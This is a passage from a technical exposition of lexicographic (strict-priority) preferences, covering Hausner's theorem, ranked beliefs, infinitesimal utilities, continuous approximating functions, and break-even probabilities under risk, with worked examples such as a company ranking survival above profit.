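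His arguments for the other axioms assume Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which requires that an agent that prefers X to Y would still prefer X after giving up some small amount of something it cares about. This assumption doesn't by itself exclude lexicographic agents, which can satisfy it and still violate the continuity axiom. For example, a lexicographic agent whose lowest goal is to have more money satisfies it if money is divisible. If X is better than Y on a higher goal, no payment changes that, and if X is better only on money, it remains better after a small enough payment.

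The continuity axiom affects real choices, such as whether a company will accept a one-in-a-million risk of bankruptcy for a large profit. The blog post *Money pumping* understates its importance by calling it "a technical assumption". But the money-pump arguments give a lexicographic agent no reason, by its own standards, to change its preferences.

### Duties without a price

The positive case for dropping continuity is that some duties seem to have no price. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* expresses this idea as an axiom called Safety First, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies a similar idea to a robot's duty to obey an instruction to shut down. Safety First concerns an outcome d, such as a disaster, that is worse than everything else in a strict sense. For all lotteries p and q that carry no risk of d,

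εd + (1 − ε)p ≺ q for every ε > 0.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that this contradicts continuity, because when p and q are safe lotteries and p ≻ q, no mixture of p and d is exactly as good as q.

A person can refuse any sum of money to break a duty and still satisfy continuity, so an ordinary preference is easy to mistake for one that violates the axiom. Suppose that keeping the duty has utility 2, and that the utility of money rises towards 1 but never reaches it. This person would refuse any sum to break the duty for certain. But they would accept a 40 percent risk of breaking it in return for enough money, because the gamble is worth almost 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2. To violate continuity, they would also have to refuse every risk of breaking it, however small.

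Whether that is plausible depends on how the modeller words the duty. People who would never kill for money still drive to work. If the duty is to minimise the chance of causing a death, driving violates it, and the duty raises the same problem as a strict preference for lifespan. If the duty is never to kill deliberately, driving and staying at home satisfy it equally, so the driver can give it strict priority and still go to work. A modeller should therefore drop continuity only for an agent that would refuse every risk to the first goal as the model defines it.

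### Hausner's theorem

Without continuity, expected utility survives in a more general form. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes. Hausner proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, u_d such that

p ≽ q if and only if (E_p[u₁], …, E_p[u_d]) ≥_L (E_q[u₁], …, E_q[u_d]).

Here E_p[u₁] is the expected value of u₁ under lottery p, and ≥_L means that the two lists are equal or that the left one has the larger number at the first place where they differ. The agent compares lotteries by the expected value of u₁, then of u₂ if they tie, and so on. If continuity also holds, one utility is enough, and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

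The theorem assumes only three axioms about choices between lotteries. If no single utility can represent the agent's preferences, these axioms imply that the agent ranks its goals. Theories that give up independence allow other kinds of preferences, but an agent that gives up only continuity must have lexicographic preferences.

The proof treats each lottery as a point in space, with one coordinate for the probability of each outcome. For a finite set of outcomes, it can go as follows.

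1. Independence implies that the agent's preference between p and q depends only on the difference p − q, which is a change in the probabilities. Call a change good if it makes a lottery better, bad if it makes it worse, and neutral otherwise. The sum of two good changes is good, and so is any positive multiple of a good change.
2. The good changes therefore form a convex set, and the bad changes form its mirror image. Some flat surface through zero separates the two. Let u₁ be the utility whose expected value rises as a change moves away from the surface on the good side. Every change that raises the expected value of u₁ is then good.
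3. Changes along the surface leave the expected value of u₁ the same. If continuity holds, they are all neutral and the proof is finished. If it fails, some of them are good and others are bad.
4. The surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Repeating the argument inside the surface gives u₂, then u₃, until only neutral changes remain.

With three outcomes, the lotteries form a two-dimensional triangle, so the agent needs at most two utilities. With m outcomes, it needs at most m − 1. For the agent that ranks lotteries over A, B and C by the probability of A and then by the probability of B, the separating surface is a line in the triangle along which the probability of A is constant. Along this line, the agent prefers lotteries with a higher probability of B, so u₂ is 1 for B and 0 for A and C.

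Pedersen and Alexander (2025) set out the more general mathematics behind this result in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*. Two quantities have the same order of magnitude if some whole-number multiple of each exceeds the other. Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that real numbers can represent the quantities in an ordered system if they all have the same order of magnitude. If there are several orders of magnitude, Hahn's embedding theorem represents each quantity by a list of real numbers, one for each order of magnitude, and compares the lists lexicographically. Hausner and James Wendel proved the theorem for real vector spaces in 1952, and Hausner then applied it to utility.

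### Ranking four lotteries

Suppose a company puts survival strictly above profit and must choose one of four plans. Let u₁ be 1 if the company survives and 0 if it goes bankrupt. Let u₂ be its profit in millions of dollars, or 0 if it goes bankrupt.

| Plan | Possible results | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 98% profit of 10, 2% bankruptcy | 0.980 | 9.8 |
| Expand | 49% profit of 40, 49% profit of 0, 2% bankruptcy | 0.980 | 19.6 |
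| Merge | 97.9% profit of 100, 2.1% bankruptcy | 0.979 | 97.9 |
| Retrench | 99% profit of 0, 1% bankruptcy | 0.990 | 0 |

Retrenching comes first because it has the highest chance of survival, although it earns nothing. Holding and expanding tie on survival, so expected profit decides between them and expanding wins. Merging comes last because its chance of survival is a tenth of a percentage point lower, and its much larger profit makes no difference. The ranking is

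Retrench ≻ Expand ≻ Hold ≻ Merge.

An ordinary utility function with a large enough weight on survival ranks these four plans the same way, but it would rank the merger higher if the extra risk were small enough.

Comparing the second utilities in the last column is meaningful only between plans that tie on the first. The modeller can change only the zero and the unit of u₁, but can also add any multiple of u₁ to u₂, because u₂ matters only when u₁ is tied. For instance, if the modeller counts bankruptcy as a loss of 1,000 in u₂, the expected values for Hold, Expand, Merge and Retrench become −10.2, −0.4, 76.9 and −10. The ranking of the plans stays the same, even though Hold now has a lower second utility than Retrench instead of a higher one.

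Both utilities can be functions of the same good. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, considers a gambler who prefers the higher expected return and, if two gambles tie on that, the smaller variance. The utilities u₁ = x and u₂ = −x², applied in that order, represent these preferences. Variance is not the expected value of a fixed utility function, because it depends on the gamble's mean, but among gambles with the same mean, a smaller variance means a smaller average squared return. For example, $10 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $20 both have a mean of $10, but their average squared returns are 100 and 200, so the gambler takes the certain $10.

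### How many utilities, and how much computing

Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem too generally, with a finite list of utilities for any set of outcomes. As Nakamura explains, Hausner's axioms can yield an infinite list when the lotteries form a space of infinite dimension. An example is an endless series of outcomes in which any chance of getting one outcome, however small, is preferred to getting the next for certain, so each outcome needs its own utility in the list.

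Nakamura adds an axiom that limits the agent to n utilities. For n = 1 it is a form of the Archimedean axiom. For n = 2 it concerns four lotteries with x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w. If any chance of x, with z otherwise, is better than y, then some small enough chance of y, with w otherwise, must be worse than z. Suppose that x saves a life, y saves a limb, z saves some money and w saves nothing. An agent that prefers any chance of saving a life to surely saving a limb, and any chance of saving a limb to surely saving the money, violates this axiom and needs at least three utilities. A modeller can ask about such choices to find out how many utilities to include.

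Shakerinava and colleagues show that two utilities are enough in the simplest case, where there is one disastrous outcome of the Safety First kind and continuity holds among the safe lotteries. They also extend ranked utilities to sequences of decisions.

The amount of computation grows with the number of levels. The modeller first finds the highest achievable expected value of u₁, then maximises u₂ among the options that reach it, and continues down the list. Most optimisation software is designed for a single objective, so each level usually needs a separate run with an additional constraint.

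The arithmetic must also be exact. In the usual computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so a program could rank one plan above an equally safe one without comparing their profits. Working in fractions solves this problem if the modeller knows the probabilities. Probabilities estimated from simulations or noisy data will rarely tie exactly, so the second utility will have little effect whatever the agent's real priorities are.

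### Ranked beliefs

An agent's beliefs can also make it behave as if it had strict priorities. Suppose a museum's head of security worries about burglars and considers theft by staff so unlikely that it matters only in choosing between plans that are equally good against burglars. This person may think the two crimes equally bad, so we can't conclude from their choices that they mind a burglary more.

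*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) gives a theory of such agents. The agent has one utility function u and a list of probability distributions p₁, …, p_K over the possible states of the world. This list is called a lexicographic probability system. To compare two actions, the agent calculates the expected value of u for each under p₁. If the actions tie, it uses p₂, and so on.

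Their example is the throw of a die, which could land on any of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners. The agent's first distribution gives each face a probability of 1/6, and its second gives each edge a probability of 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is more than 1 and the second if v is less than 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first distribution, so the agent compares them under the second and prefers the bet that pays on edges. No value of v makes the agent indifferent, so its preferences violate the Archimedean axiom.

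Blume and colleagues wanted such a theory to solve two problems with ordinary expected utility. An agent that gives an event zero probability doesn't care what happens if the event occurs, so it may choose a dominated action, one that is never better than some other action and is sometimes worse. The agent's beliefs are also undefined if the event does occur. A modeller could solve both problems by giving every event a positive probability, but in a game this would prevent a player from being sure of an opponent's move. With ranked beliefs, the player can expect the move with probability 1 at the first level and still prepare for a mistake. If every state has a positive probability at some level, the agent never chooses a dominated action. When something unexpected happens, the agent discards the distributions that gave the event zero probability and updates the others by Bayes' rule. For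 instance, someone who learns that the die did not land on a face uses the distribution over edges.

In the proof, the utility function turns each action into a list of numbers, one for each state. Hausner's theorem then gives a ranked series of weighted sums of those numbers, and suitable rescaling turns the weights into probabilities. The agent therefore needs at most as many levels as there are states.

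Ranked beliefs and ranked utilities describe different agents. Blume and colleagues keep the Archimedean axiom for the prizes within any one state, so their agent has an ordinary rate of exchange between all prizes. A modeller can tell the two kinds of agent apart by offering lotteries with known odds. The head of security would accept a slightly higher known risk of burglary in exchange for a large enough reduction in a known risk of theft by staff, but an agent that values preventing burglary strictly above everything else would refuse.

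In this theory, two states can each be infinitely more likely than a third even though the event that one of the two occurs is not. Suppose an agent's beliefs about a coin landing on heads, tails or its edge are (1/2, 1/2, 0) at the first level and (1/2, 0, 1/2) at the second. Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but the event "heads or tails" is not. The agent prefers payoffs of (2, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), since both average 1 at the first level and the first bet has the higher average at the second, 1 against 1/2. Adding a payoff of 2 on the edge to the second bet raises its second-level average to 3/2 and reverses the preference. This cannot happen if no state has a positive probability at more than one level.

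Statistical independence is harder to define as well. With ordinary probabilities, two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities or, equivalently, if learning about one never changes the agent's preferences between bets on the other. Blume and colleagues give an example, due to the economist Roger Myerson, in which ranked beliefs satisfy the condition on preferences but cannot be represented as a product of separate probabilities. A modeller who assumes that two opponents make mistakes independently must therefore say which definition applies, and the choice can affect which outcomes count as equilibria.

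Economists still use the method. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), a planner with ranked beliefs chooses the rules of an economic mechanism. The planner's best choices also outperform the alternatives under particular sequences of ordinary beliefs that put less and less weight on the lower-ranked beliefs. A modeller can thus use ranked beliefs instead of specifying very small probabilities.

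### Utilities with infinitesimals

Another approach keeps a single utility but enlarges the number system. An infinitesimal is a number ε that is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. No real number has this property, but there are consistent number systems that contain the real numbers and infinitesimals as well. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, uses one to represent the lexicographic ranking of two divisible goods, which has no real-valued utility function. The utility of r units of the first good and s units of the second is

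u(r, s) = r + εs.

If one bundle has more of the first good, the difference is a positive real number. The difference in the second good is infinitesimal once multiplied by ε, so it can't outweigh the first. If the bundles have the same amount of the first good, the one with more of the second has the higher utility. For n goods, the utility is r₁ + εr₂ + … + εⁿ⁻¹rₙ. The quantities must be finite, because an infinite amount of the second good might not be negligible even when multiplied by ε.

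Rizza's result concerns sure bundles, but expected values work in the same way. In the company's case, expanding is worth 0.980 + 19.6ε and merging is worth 0.979 + 97.9ε. The difference is 0.001 − 78.3ε, which is positive for any infinitesimal ε. Pedersen and Alexander consider an agent that can compare any two gambles with numerical payoffs. They prove that if the agent's preferences meet a coherence condition, an expected value in some extension of the real numbers represents those preferences. The numbers they use are series in powers of ε, and a series is positive if its first nonzero coefficient is positive.

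With infinitesimal utilities, an agent with a strict priority also has a break-even probability, but it is infinitesimal. Let A, B and C have utilities 1, ε and 0, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. A lottery that gives A with probability ε, and C otherwise, is then exactly as good as B. Because ε is smaller than every positive real number, no real probability makes the agent indifferent.

Blume and colleagues show that infinitesimals also work for beliefs, since a single probability distribution with infinitesimal values can replace a list of distributions. Suppose the die lands on an edge with infinitesimal probability ε and on a corner with probability ε². The usual formula then gives the probability of an edge, given that the die did not land on a face, as ε/(ε + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε), which is infinitely close to 1. Blume and colleagues find the single distribution easier to use for some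 questions, such as independence, and the list easier for others.

The main advantage of infinitesimals is that the modeller can add, multiply and divide utilities and probabilities as usual, which helps in proofs. They don't save computation, because a program would store r + εs as the pair (r, s) and compare pairs lexicographically. Rizza shows that there are uncountably many infinitesimals to choose from, and all of them represent the same preferences, so no experiment could measure the agent's ε.

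The usual construction of such number systems also has a technical drawback in that it relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that they exist without showing how to build one. Rizza also describes a simpler system that does not need this axiom. Its numbers are infinite sequences of real numbers, and one sequence is larger than another if its terms are larger from some point on. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … then serves as ε. Some sequences cannot be compared, such as 1, −1, 1, −1, … and 0, 0, 0, …, but any two utilities of the form r + εs can be.

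In this system the utility of a bundle (r, s) is the sequence r + s, r + s/2, r + s/3, and so on. Each term is a continuous utility function, and the relative weight on the first good grows from one term to the next. For the bundles (1, 0) and (0, 5), the nth term gives utilities of 1 and 5/n, so the functions agree with the lexicographic ranking from the sixth term on. For (0.01, 0) and (0, 5), they agree only after the five-hundredth. Every pair of bundles is eventually ranked correctly, but no single function ranks all pairs correctly.

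## Building a continuous function that comes close

Ranked utilities and infinitesimals describe a lexicographic agent exactly, but many economic models and most optimisation software need a single real-valued function, often a continuous one. The modeller then has to choose a function that gets most of the agent's choices right, and know which ones it gets wrong. This is easier for sure outcomes than for lotteries, because a choice between sure outcomes depends only on the order of their utilities.

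### What a continuous function gives up

When both goods are continuously divisible, any continuous function either depends only on the first good or reverses some of the agent's preferences. Suppose that f is continuous and never reverses a preference. Then f(x′, s) ≥ f(x, t) whenever x′ > x, whatever the amounts s and t of the second good. As x′ falls towards x, continuity gives f(x, s) ≥ f(x, t). Swapping s and t gives the opposite inequality, so f(x, s) = f(x, t) and f depends only on the first good.

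Aryal reaches this conclusion for linear functions αx₁ + βx₂, but wrongly attributes it to continuity. He says that many positive values of β are possible until the modeller requires continuity, but all these functions are already continuous. The ordering itself rules out a positive β, because a large enough amount of the second good would then outweigh a unit of the first.

A function of the first good alone cannot rank options that tie on that good. When many options tie, the modeller will therefore usually accept some reversals. The standard constructions differ mainly in where those reversals occur.

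### A weighted sum

The simplest construction is

U = u₁ + εu₂,

where ε is a small positive number. This sum gives the same ranking as a large weight W = 1/ε on the first goal. If option A is better than B by Δ₁ on the first goal and worse by Δ₂ on the second, the sum ranks A above B exactly when ε < Δ₁/Δ₂. With ε = 0.01, for example, it correctly ranks the bundle (3,0) above (2,50) but wrongly ranks it below (2,150). If two options tie on the first goal, any positive ε ranks them correctly.

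On a finite menu, if δ is the smallest non-zero difference in u₁ and R is the largest difference in u₂, any ε below δ/R reproduces the lexicographic ranking exactly. With several yes-or-no attributes, each weight must exceed the sum of all the later ones. For example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 could represent a phone buyer who puts a good camera first, long battery life second and a light case third, since the camera's weight of 4 exceeds the other two weights' total of 3. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* gives the exact conditions for discrete attributes.

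With divisible goods, a weight that works at one set of prices can fail at another. Suppose an agent has $100, the first good costs $1 a unit, and U = x + 0.01y. If the second good also costs $1, the agent buys only the first, as a lexicographic agent would. But if the price of the second good falls below one cent, the agent spends everything on it. At a tenth of a cent, it buys 100,000 units.

This shopping problem is a small linear program, meaning that its goals and constraints are all linear. For any given linear program with a solution, some small enough ε gives exactly the lexicographic solution, because there are only finitely many corner points to compare. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) describes this as well known. It uses powers of a large number N as weights, such as N², N and 1 for three goals, and notes that in earlier results N depends on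 the limits set by the constraints.

Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, worked out when a small weight ε on the second goal gives exactly the lexicographic solutions in the wider class of convex problems. Suppose an agent cares only about the second goal but receives a penalty of μ for each unit by which it falls short of the best possible result on the first. If some finite μ is large enough that the agent gains nothing by falling short, then every ε below 1/μ gives exactly the lexicographic solutions. Otherwise, no ε does.

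When trade-offs are smooth, often no positive weight ε on the lower-priority goal reproduces the lexicographic choice exactly. Suppose a factory can choose any output x between 0 and 1, which causes damage x² and earns profit x. If avoiding damage has strict priority, the factory produces nothing. But the weighted sum −x² + εx is largest at x = ε/2, which is 0.005 when ε is 0.01. Output is positive for every positive ε because the first small amount of output causes almost no damage but earns profit at the full rate. Friedlander and Tseng give a three-variable example in which the weighted solution likewise converges to the lexicographic one but never equals it.

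Very small weights also cause numerical trouble. In the usual computer arithmetic, 1,000 + 10⁻¹⁴ rounds to 1,000, so a second goal with that little weight has no effect. The *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022), a manual for optimisation software, warns that large weights can make the calculation unstable and that the solver may ignore small ones. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) compares optimising a single weighted sum with optimising one goal at a time.

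### A second term with a ceiling

The weighted sum fails because a large enough amount of the second good can outweigh anything. A bounded second term prevents this. When the first good comes in whole units n, the function

U = n + y/(1 + y)

is exact because its second term rises towards 1 as y grows but never reaches it. No amount of the second good is therefore worth a whole unit of the first. For instance, (1, 1,000) is worth about 1.999 and (2,0) is worth 2.

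The second term must approach its ceiling without reaching it. If it were min(y, 1), (1,1) would tie with (2,0), and the agent would be indifferent between 1 unit of the second good and 1,000 units. The term y/(1 + y) avoids both problems because it keeps rising as y grows but never reaches 1.

Other bounded terms work equally well. The function n + 1 − e^(−ky) has the same asymptote and approaches it faster when k is larger. Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, uses arctan(y)/π, which lies between −1/2 and 1/2 and so also allows negative y. All of these functions rank sure outcomes identically, so k matters only when the agent faces risk.

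On a computer, though, y/(1 + y) is safer than the exponential. When k is 1 and y is 40, standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − e^(−40) to 1, so (1,40) ties with (2,0). With y/(1 + y), this doesn't happen until y is in the quadrillions.

A bounded term can even give an exact function when the first good can come in any rational quantity. In *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) list these quantities and assign each a gap on the number line, with the gaps adding up to less than 1. Each quantity's position is the sum of the gaps of all smaller quantities plus half its own. A bounded function then compresses the utility of the second good to fit inside the gap. Zheng gives a similar formula, but it is wrong because it adds up the gaps of quantities earlier in the list rather than smaller ones, and no list contains all the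 rational numbers in increasing order.

Shi and colleagues prove that, for any number of goods, a lexicographic ranking has a utility function if and only if every good except possibly the lowest-priority one has countably many levels. Their function for rational quantities must be discontinuous, so a modeller who needs continuity can't use it.

If the first good is continuously divisible, x + y/(1 + y) is continuous but ranks some bundles in the wrong order. For example, it assigns 1 to (1, 0) and 1.4 to (0.9, 1), although the lexicographic order ranks (1, 0) higher. An agent with this function that starts with none of the second good would give up an amount d of the first, where d is less than 1, for any amount of the second above d/(1 − d). That threshold is about 0.11 units when d is 0.1 and 99 units when d is 0.99. The agent would not give up 1 or more units of the first good for any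 amount of the second.

The modeller can confine the mistakes to smaller differences by scaling down the second term:

U = x + εy/(1 + y).

This function correctly ranks every pair of bundles that differ by at least ε on the first good, however much of the second good they contain. If ε = 0.01, for example, (1, 0) beats (0.99, y) for every y. The weighted sum guarantees this only if the second good is limited. The bounded term is therefore the better choice when the modeller can name a difference on the first good that is too small to matter.

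### Cobb–Douglas utility

Economists often describe consumers with the Cobb–Douglas function

U = x^(1−ε) y^ε,

and Peter Bernholz has used it to model believers who rank one aim above everything else. Its logarithm, (1 − ε) ln x + ε ln y, ranks bundles in the same way and is easier to work with.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 and each good costs 1 a unit. At the best bundle, the last unit of money must add as much utility when spent on one good as on the other, so

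(1 − ε)/x = ε/y.

Together with x + y = 100, this gives x = 100(1 − ε) and y = 100ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent buys 99 units of the first good and 1 of the second, while the lexicographic agent buys 100 units of the first and none of the second.

A Cobb–Douglas agent spends the same share of its budget on the second good at any price. If the second good costs a tenth of a cent, an agent with $100 still spends only $1 on it and gets 1,000 units. The weighted-sum agent spends all its money on the second good at that price. The error from Cobb–Douglas utility is small at every set of prices, while the error from the weighted sum is zero at some prices and very large at others.

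Cobb–Douglas utility fails badly when a bundle contains none of one good. All such bundles have utility 0, so (100, 0) ties with (0, 100) and (0, 0) and ranks below (0.01, 0.01). The bundle that the lexicographic agent buys therefore has the lowest possible utility. Reducing ε doesn't help, because (2, 0) has utility 0 and (1, 1) has utility 1 for every ε.

Bundles near the axis also cause trouble. With ε = 0.01, an agent that has 100 units of the first good and 0.001 of the second would give up a whole unit of the first to raise the second to 0.0028. This happens because ln y falls without limit as y approaches 0, so even a very small weight cannot make it negligible.

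A simple repair is to replace y with 1 + y. The bundle (100,0) then has a utility of about 95.5 when ε is 0.01. With the same budget and prices, the agent buys only 0.01 units of the second good. If ε is below 1/101, it buys none, as a lexicographic agent would. But the share it spends on the second good now depends on the price, and bundles with none of the first good still tie.

### Utility with a subsistence level

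Sometimes the first good has priority only up to a threshold, as drinking water does. A common function for this case is

U = α ln(x − γ) + (1 − α) ln y, for x > γ,

where γ is the amount of the first good that the agent needs to subsist. Economists call it Stone–Geary utility, after Roy Geary, who derived it, and Richard Stone, who first estimated the demand equations that follow from it. As x falls towards γ, utility falls without limit. Starting from any bundle above the threshold, no amount of the second good can therefore compensate the agent for dropping all the way to γ.

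The agent first buys γ units of the first good, then spends a share α of the remaining budget on the first good and 1 − α on the second. Suppose γ is 60, the budget is 100 and both prices are 1. With α = 0.01, the agent buys 60.4 units of the first good and 39.6 of the second. An agent that gives the first good strict priority up to 60 units, and after that cares only about the second, buys 60 units of the first and 40 of the second. The approximation improves as α falls, so here the modeller puts a small weight on the good that has priority.

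Above the threshold, the function still gives too much weight to the first good. With the same α, an agent with the bundle (60.001, 40) would give up more than 2 units of the second good to have 60.4 units of the first, while an agent with a strict threshold would give up nothing.

The function also has no value at or below the threshold. It gives no answer for an agent with a budget of 50, and it cannot rank 50 units of the first good above 40. Setting the utility of all such bundles to minus infinity would only make them tie. For a strict threshold t, it is better to use a bounded second term:

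U = min(x, t) + εy/(1 + y).

This function is continuous and applies on both sides of the threshold. With t = 60, prices of 1 and any ε below 1, the agent buys (50, 0) with a budget of 50 and (60, 40) with a budget of 100, exactly as the threshold rule requires.

### What the functions approach

As ε goes to zero, functions like these approach lexicographic preferences only in how they rank any particular pair of bundles, although people often say that the functions themselves do.

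With ε = 1/n, the weighted sum is the nth term of Rizza's sequence of utilities. For any given pair, all terms from some point on rank it correctly, but no single term ranks all pairs correctly. The same is true of the scaled bounded term, and of Cobb–Douglas utility for bundles that contain some of each good. When the first good is continuously divisible, every continuous function that depends on the second good reverses some pair.

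The utilities themselves, however, lose the tie-breaker in the limit. As ε goes to zero, x + εy approaches x for every bundle, so only the first good counts. For example, (1,5) is worth 1 + 5ε and (1,0) is worth 1. The difference, 5ε, ranks the bundles correctly for every positive ε, but it is zero in the limit. A modeller who sets ε to zero to get the "strict" case therefore gets an agent with no second goal. The limit of Cobb–Douglas utility isn't even continuous, since it is x if the bundle contains any of the second good and 0 if it contains none.

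### What the choices approach

The agent's choices approach those of a lexicographic agent. Riane (2026), in *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu*, proves this for consumers who care first about the goods they end up with and break ties by their preferences among trading partners. The proof works for any two continuous utilities u₁ and u₂ on a compact set of options. A set of bundles of goods is compact if the quantities are bounded and the set includes its boundary.

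For each ε, let z_ε be an option that maximises u₁ + εu₂. As ε goes to zero, these options may converge to a single option or keep moving between several. A limit point is an option that z_ε comes arbitrarily close to for arbitrarily small values of ε. Every limit point z̄ solves the lexicographic problem.

1. Since z_ε is the best option for its ε, every option z satisfies u₁(z_ε) + εu₂(z_ε) ≥ u₁(z) + εu₂(z).
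2. Let ε go to zero along a sequence for which z_ε approaches z̄. The terms in ε vanish because u₂ is bounded on a compact set. This leaves u₁(z̄) ≥ u₁(z), so z̄ is best on the first goal.
3. Now let z be any option that is best on the first goal, so that u₁(z) ≥ u₁(z_ε). The inequality in step 1 can then hold only if εu₂(z_ε) ≥ εu₂(z). Dividing by ε gives u₂(z_ε) ≥ u₂(z).
4. In the limit, u₂(z̄) ≥ u₂(z). So z̄ is at least as good on the second goal as every other option that is best on the first.

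Step 3 also shows the direction of the error. For every ε, the approximating agent does at least as well on the second goal as the lexicographic agent, and never better on the first. If the lexicographic agent would choose z*, the inequality in step 1 limits the loss on the first goal:

u₁(z*) − u₁(z_ε) ≤ ε[u₂(z_ε) − u₂(z*)].

The two agents can choose very different options even when the loss on the first goal is small. If the menu contains only (1, 0) and (0.999, 100), the lexicographic agent takes (1, 0), while an agent with ε = 0.01 takes (0.999, 100) and loses only 0.001 on the first goal. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) reports a similar problem for a related ordering, which compares the worst-off components first. A procedure that accepts nearly optimal solutions at each stage can end far from any true solution, even with a very small tolerance.

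The options must also be bounded for the proof to work. Suppose the agent can choose (1, 0) or any bundle of the form (1 − 1/t, t) with t ≥ 1. A lexicographic agent takes (1, 0). But for every positive ε, the weighted sum grows without limit as t increases, so no option maximizes it.

Mathematicians use the same limit to solve optimisation problems with ranked goals. Boţ, Chenchene and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Diagonal Methods for Bilevel Optimization*, trace the method to Andrey Tikhonov's work on problems without a well-behaved solution. They point out that even when a small enough ε would give an exact solution, the modeller usually doesn't know in advance how small it must be. The modeller can solve the problem repeatedly with smaller and smaller values, but it is faster to reduce ε a little at each step of a single run. If ε shrinks faster than 1/k, where k is the number of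 steps so far, their basic algorithm still reaches the best value of the first goal but may fail to optimise the second.

Riane's result assumes that everyone else's behaviour is fixed, and it can fail if the available options change with ε. Suppose an agent must choose between (1 + 10ε, 0) and (1, 5), where the extra 10ε comes from what other people do. The weighted sum gives the first option 1 + 10ε and the second 1 + 5ε, so the agent takes the first for any positive ε, and its choices approach (1, 0) as ε shrinks. But when ε is zero, the options are (1, 0) and (1, 5), and a lexicographic agent takes (1, 5). Riane therefore warns that when many agents respond to one another, the limit of their equilibria need not be an equilibrium among agents with lexicographic preferences.

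## Setting the weight and measuring the error under risk

A lexicographic agent will give up any gain on its second goal for any chance, however small, of achieving the first. An agent with a single utility function will refuse that trade once the chance falls below some threshold. This threshold measures how badly the function approximates strict priority under risk, and the modeller can use it to choose the weight ε.

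### The break-even probability

Let A be an outcome that achieves the first goal, B an outcome that only brings a gain on the second, and C an outcome with neither. The agent chooses between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. With a utility function u, it is indifferent when p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) = u(B), that is, when p equals

p* = [u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)].

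This is the break-even probability. Below it the agent takes B, and above it the agent takes the lottery. Since u(B) lies strictly between u(C) and u(A), p* lies strictly between 0 and 1. The argument applies to every expected-utility function, continuous or not, so a smaller ε can reduce p* but cannot make it zero.

For the weighted sum u = a + εb, let A be one unit of a, B one unit of b and C nothing. Their utilities are 1, ε and 0, so p* = ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent prefers a sure B to a 0.9 percent chance of A, but would give up B for a 1.1 percent chance of A.

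The function n + y/(1 + y) does much worse, although it ranks sure outcomes correctly when the first good comes in whole units. It gives (1,0) a utility of 1 and (0,1) a utility of 1/2, so the agent prefers a sure (0,1) to any chance of (1,0) below 50 percent. For a sure (0,99), the threshold rises to 99 percent. Multiplying the second term by a small ε lowers these thresholds without changing the ranking of sure outcomes.

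The table shows how high the chance of one unit of the first good must be before the agent gives up a sure amount of the second. "None" means that even a certain unit isn't enough.

| ε | a + εb, 1 unit | a + εb, 100 units | n + εy/(1 + y), 1 unit | n + εy/(1 + y), 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 50% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | None | 5% | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | None | 0.5% | 0.99% |
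| 0.001 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.099% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.005% | 0.0099% |

The break-even probability grows in proportion to the amount of the second good with the weighted sum, but stays below ε with the bounded term, so ε bounds the error. With the bounded term and ε = 0.001, an agent will pursue any chance of at least one in a thousand of gaining a whole unit of the first good, however much of the second it has to give up.

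For both functions, p* is also the largest risk the agent will take. An agent that already has a unit of the first good will risk losing it for some amount of the second whenever the probability of loss is below the break-even probability for that amount.

Two utility functions that rank sure outcomes identically can have different break-even probabilities. Suppose an agent has the bundle (1,1) and must choose between (1,2) for certain and a chance of (2,1). With Cobb–Douglas utility and ε = 0.01, the break-even probability is about 0.7 percent. Taking the logarithm of this function preserves its ranking of sure outcomes but changes the agent's behaviour under risk, raising the break-even probability to about 1 percent.

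### A weight for a finite menu

The δ/R rule for finite menus also works when the options are lotteries. In that case δ is the smallest non-zero difference between two options in the expected value of the first goal, and R is the largest difference in the expected value of the second.

Suppose any two of an attacker's plans have either the same chance of success or chances that differ by at least 0.01, and the plans' expected profits span 50 units. Any ε below 0.01/50 = 0.0002 then preserves the lexicographic ranking. At ε = 0.0001, the largest difference in profit adds 0.005 to utility, half as much as the smallest difference in the chance of success. At ε = 0.001 it adds 0.05, so the attacker would give up almost 5 percentage points of success to move from the least profitable plan to the most profitable one.

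The company that put survival strictly above profit had four plans, with these chances of survival and expected profits in millions of dollars: Retrench (0.990, 0), Expand (0.980, 19.6), Hold (0.980, 9.8) and Merge (0.979, 97.9). Since δ is 0.001 and R is 97.9, the rule allows any ε below about 0.0000102. This limit is slightly lower than necessary, because the ranking stays correct until ε reaches about 0.0000114, where Merge overtakes Hold. If the modeller only needs the company's best choice, ε can be about ten times larger, because Retrench ranks first until ε reaches 0.000112.

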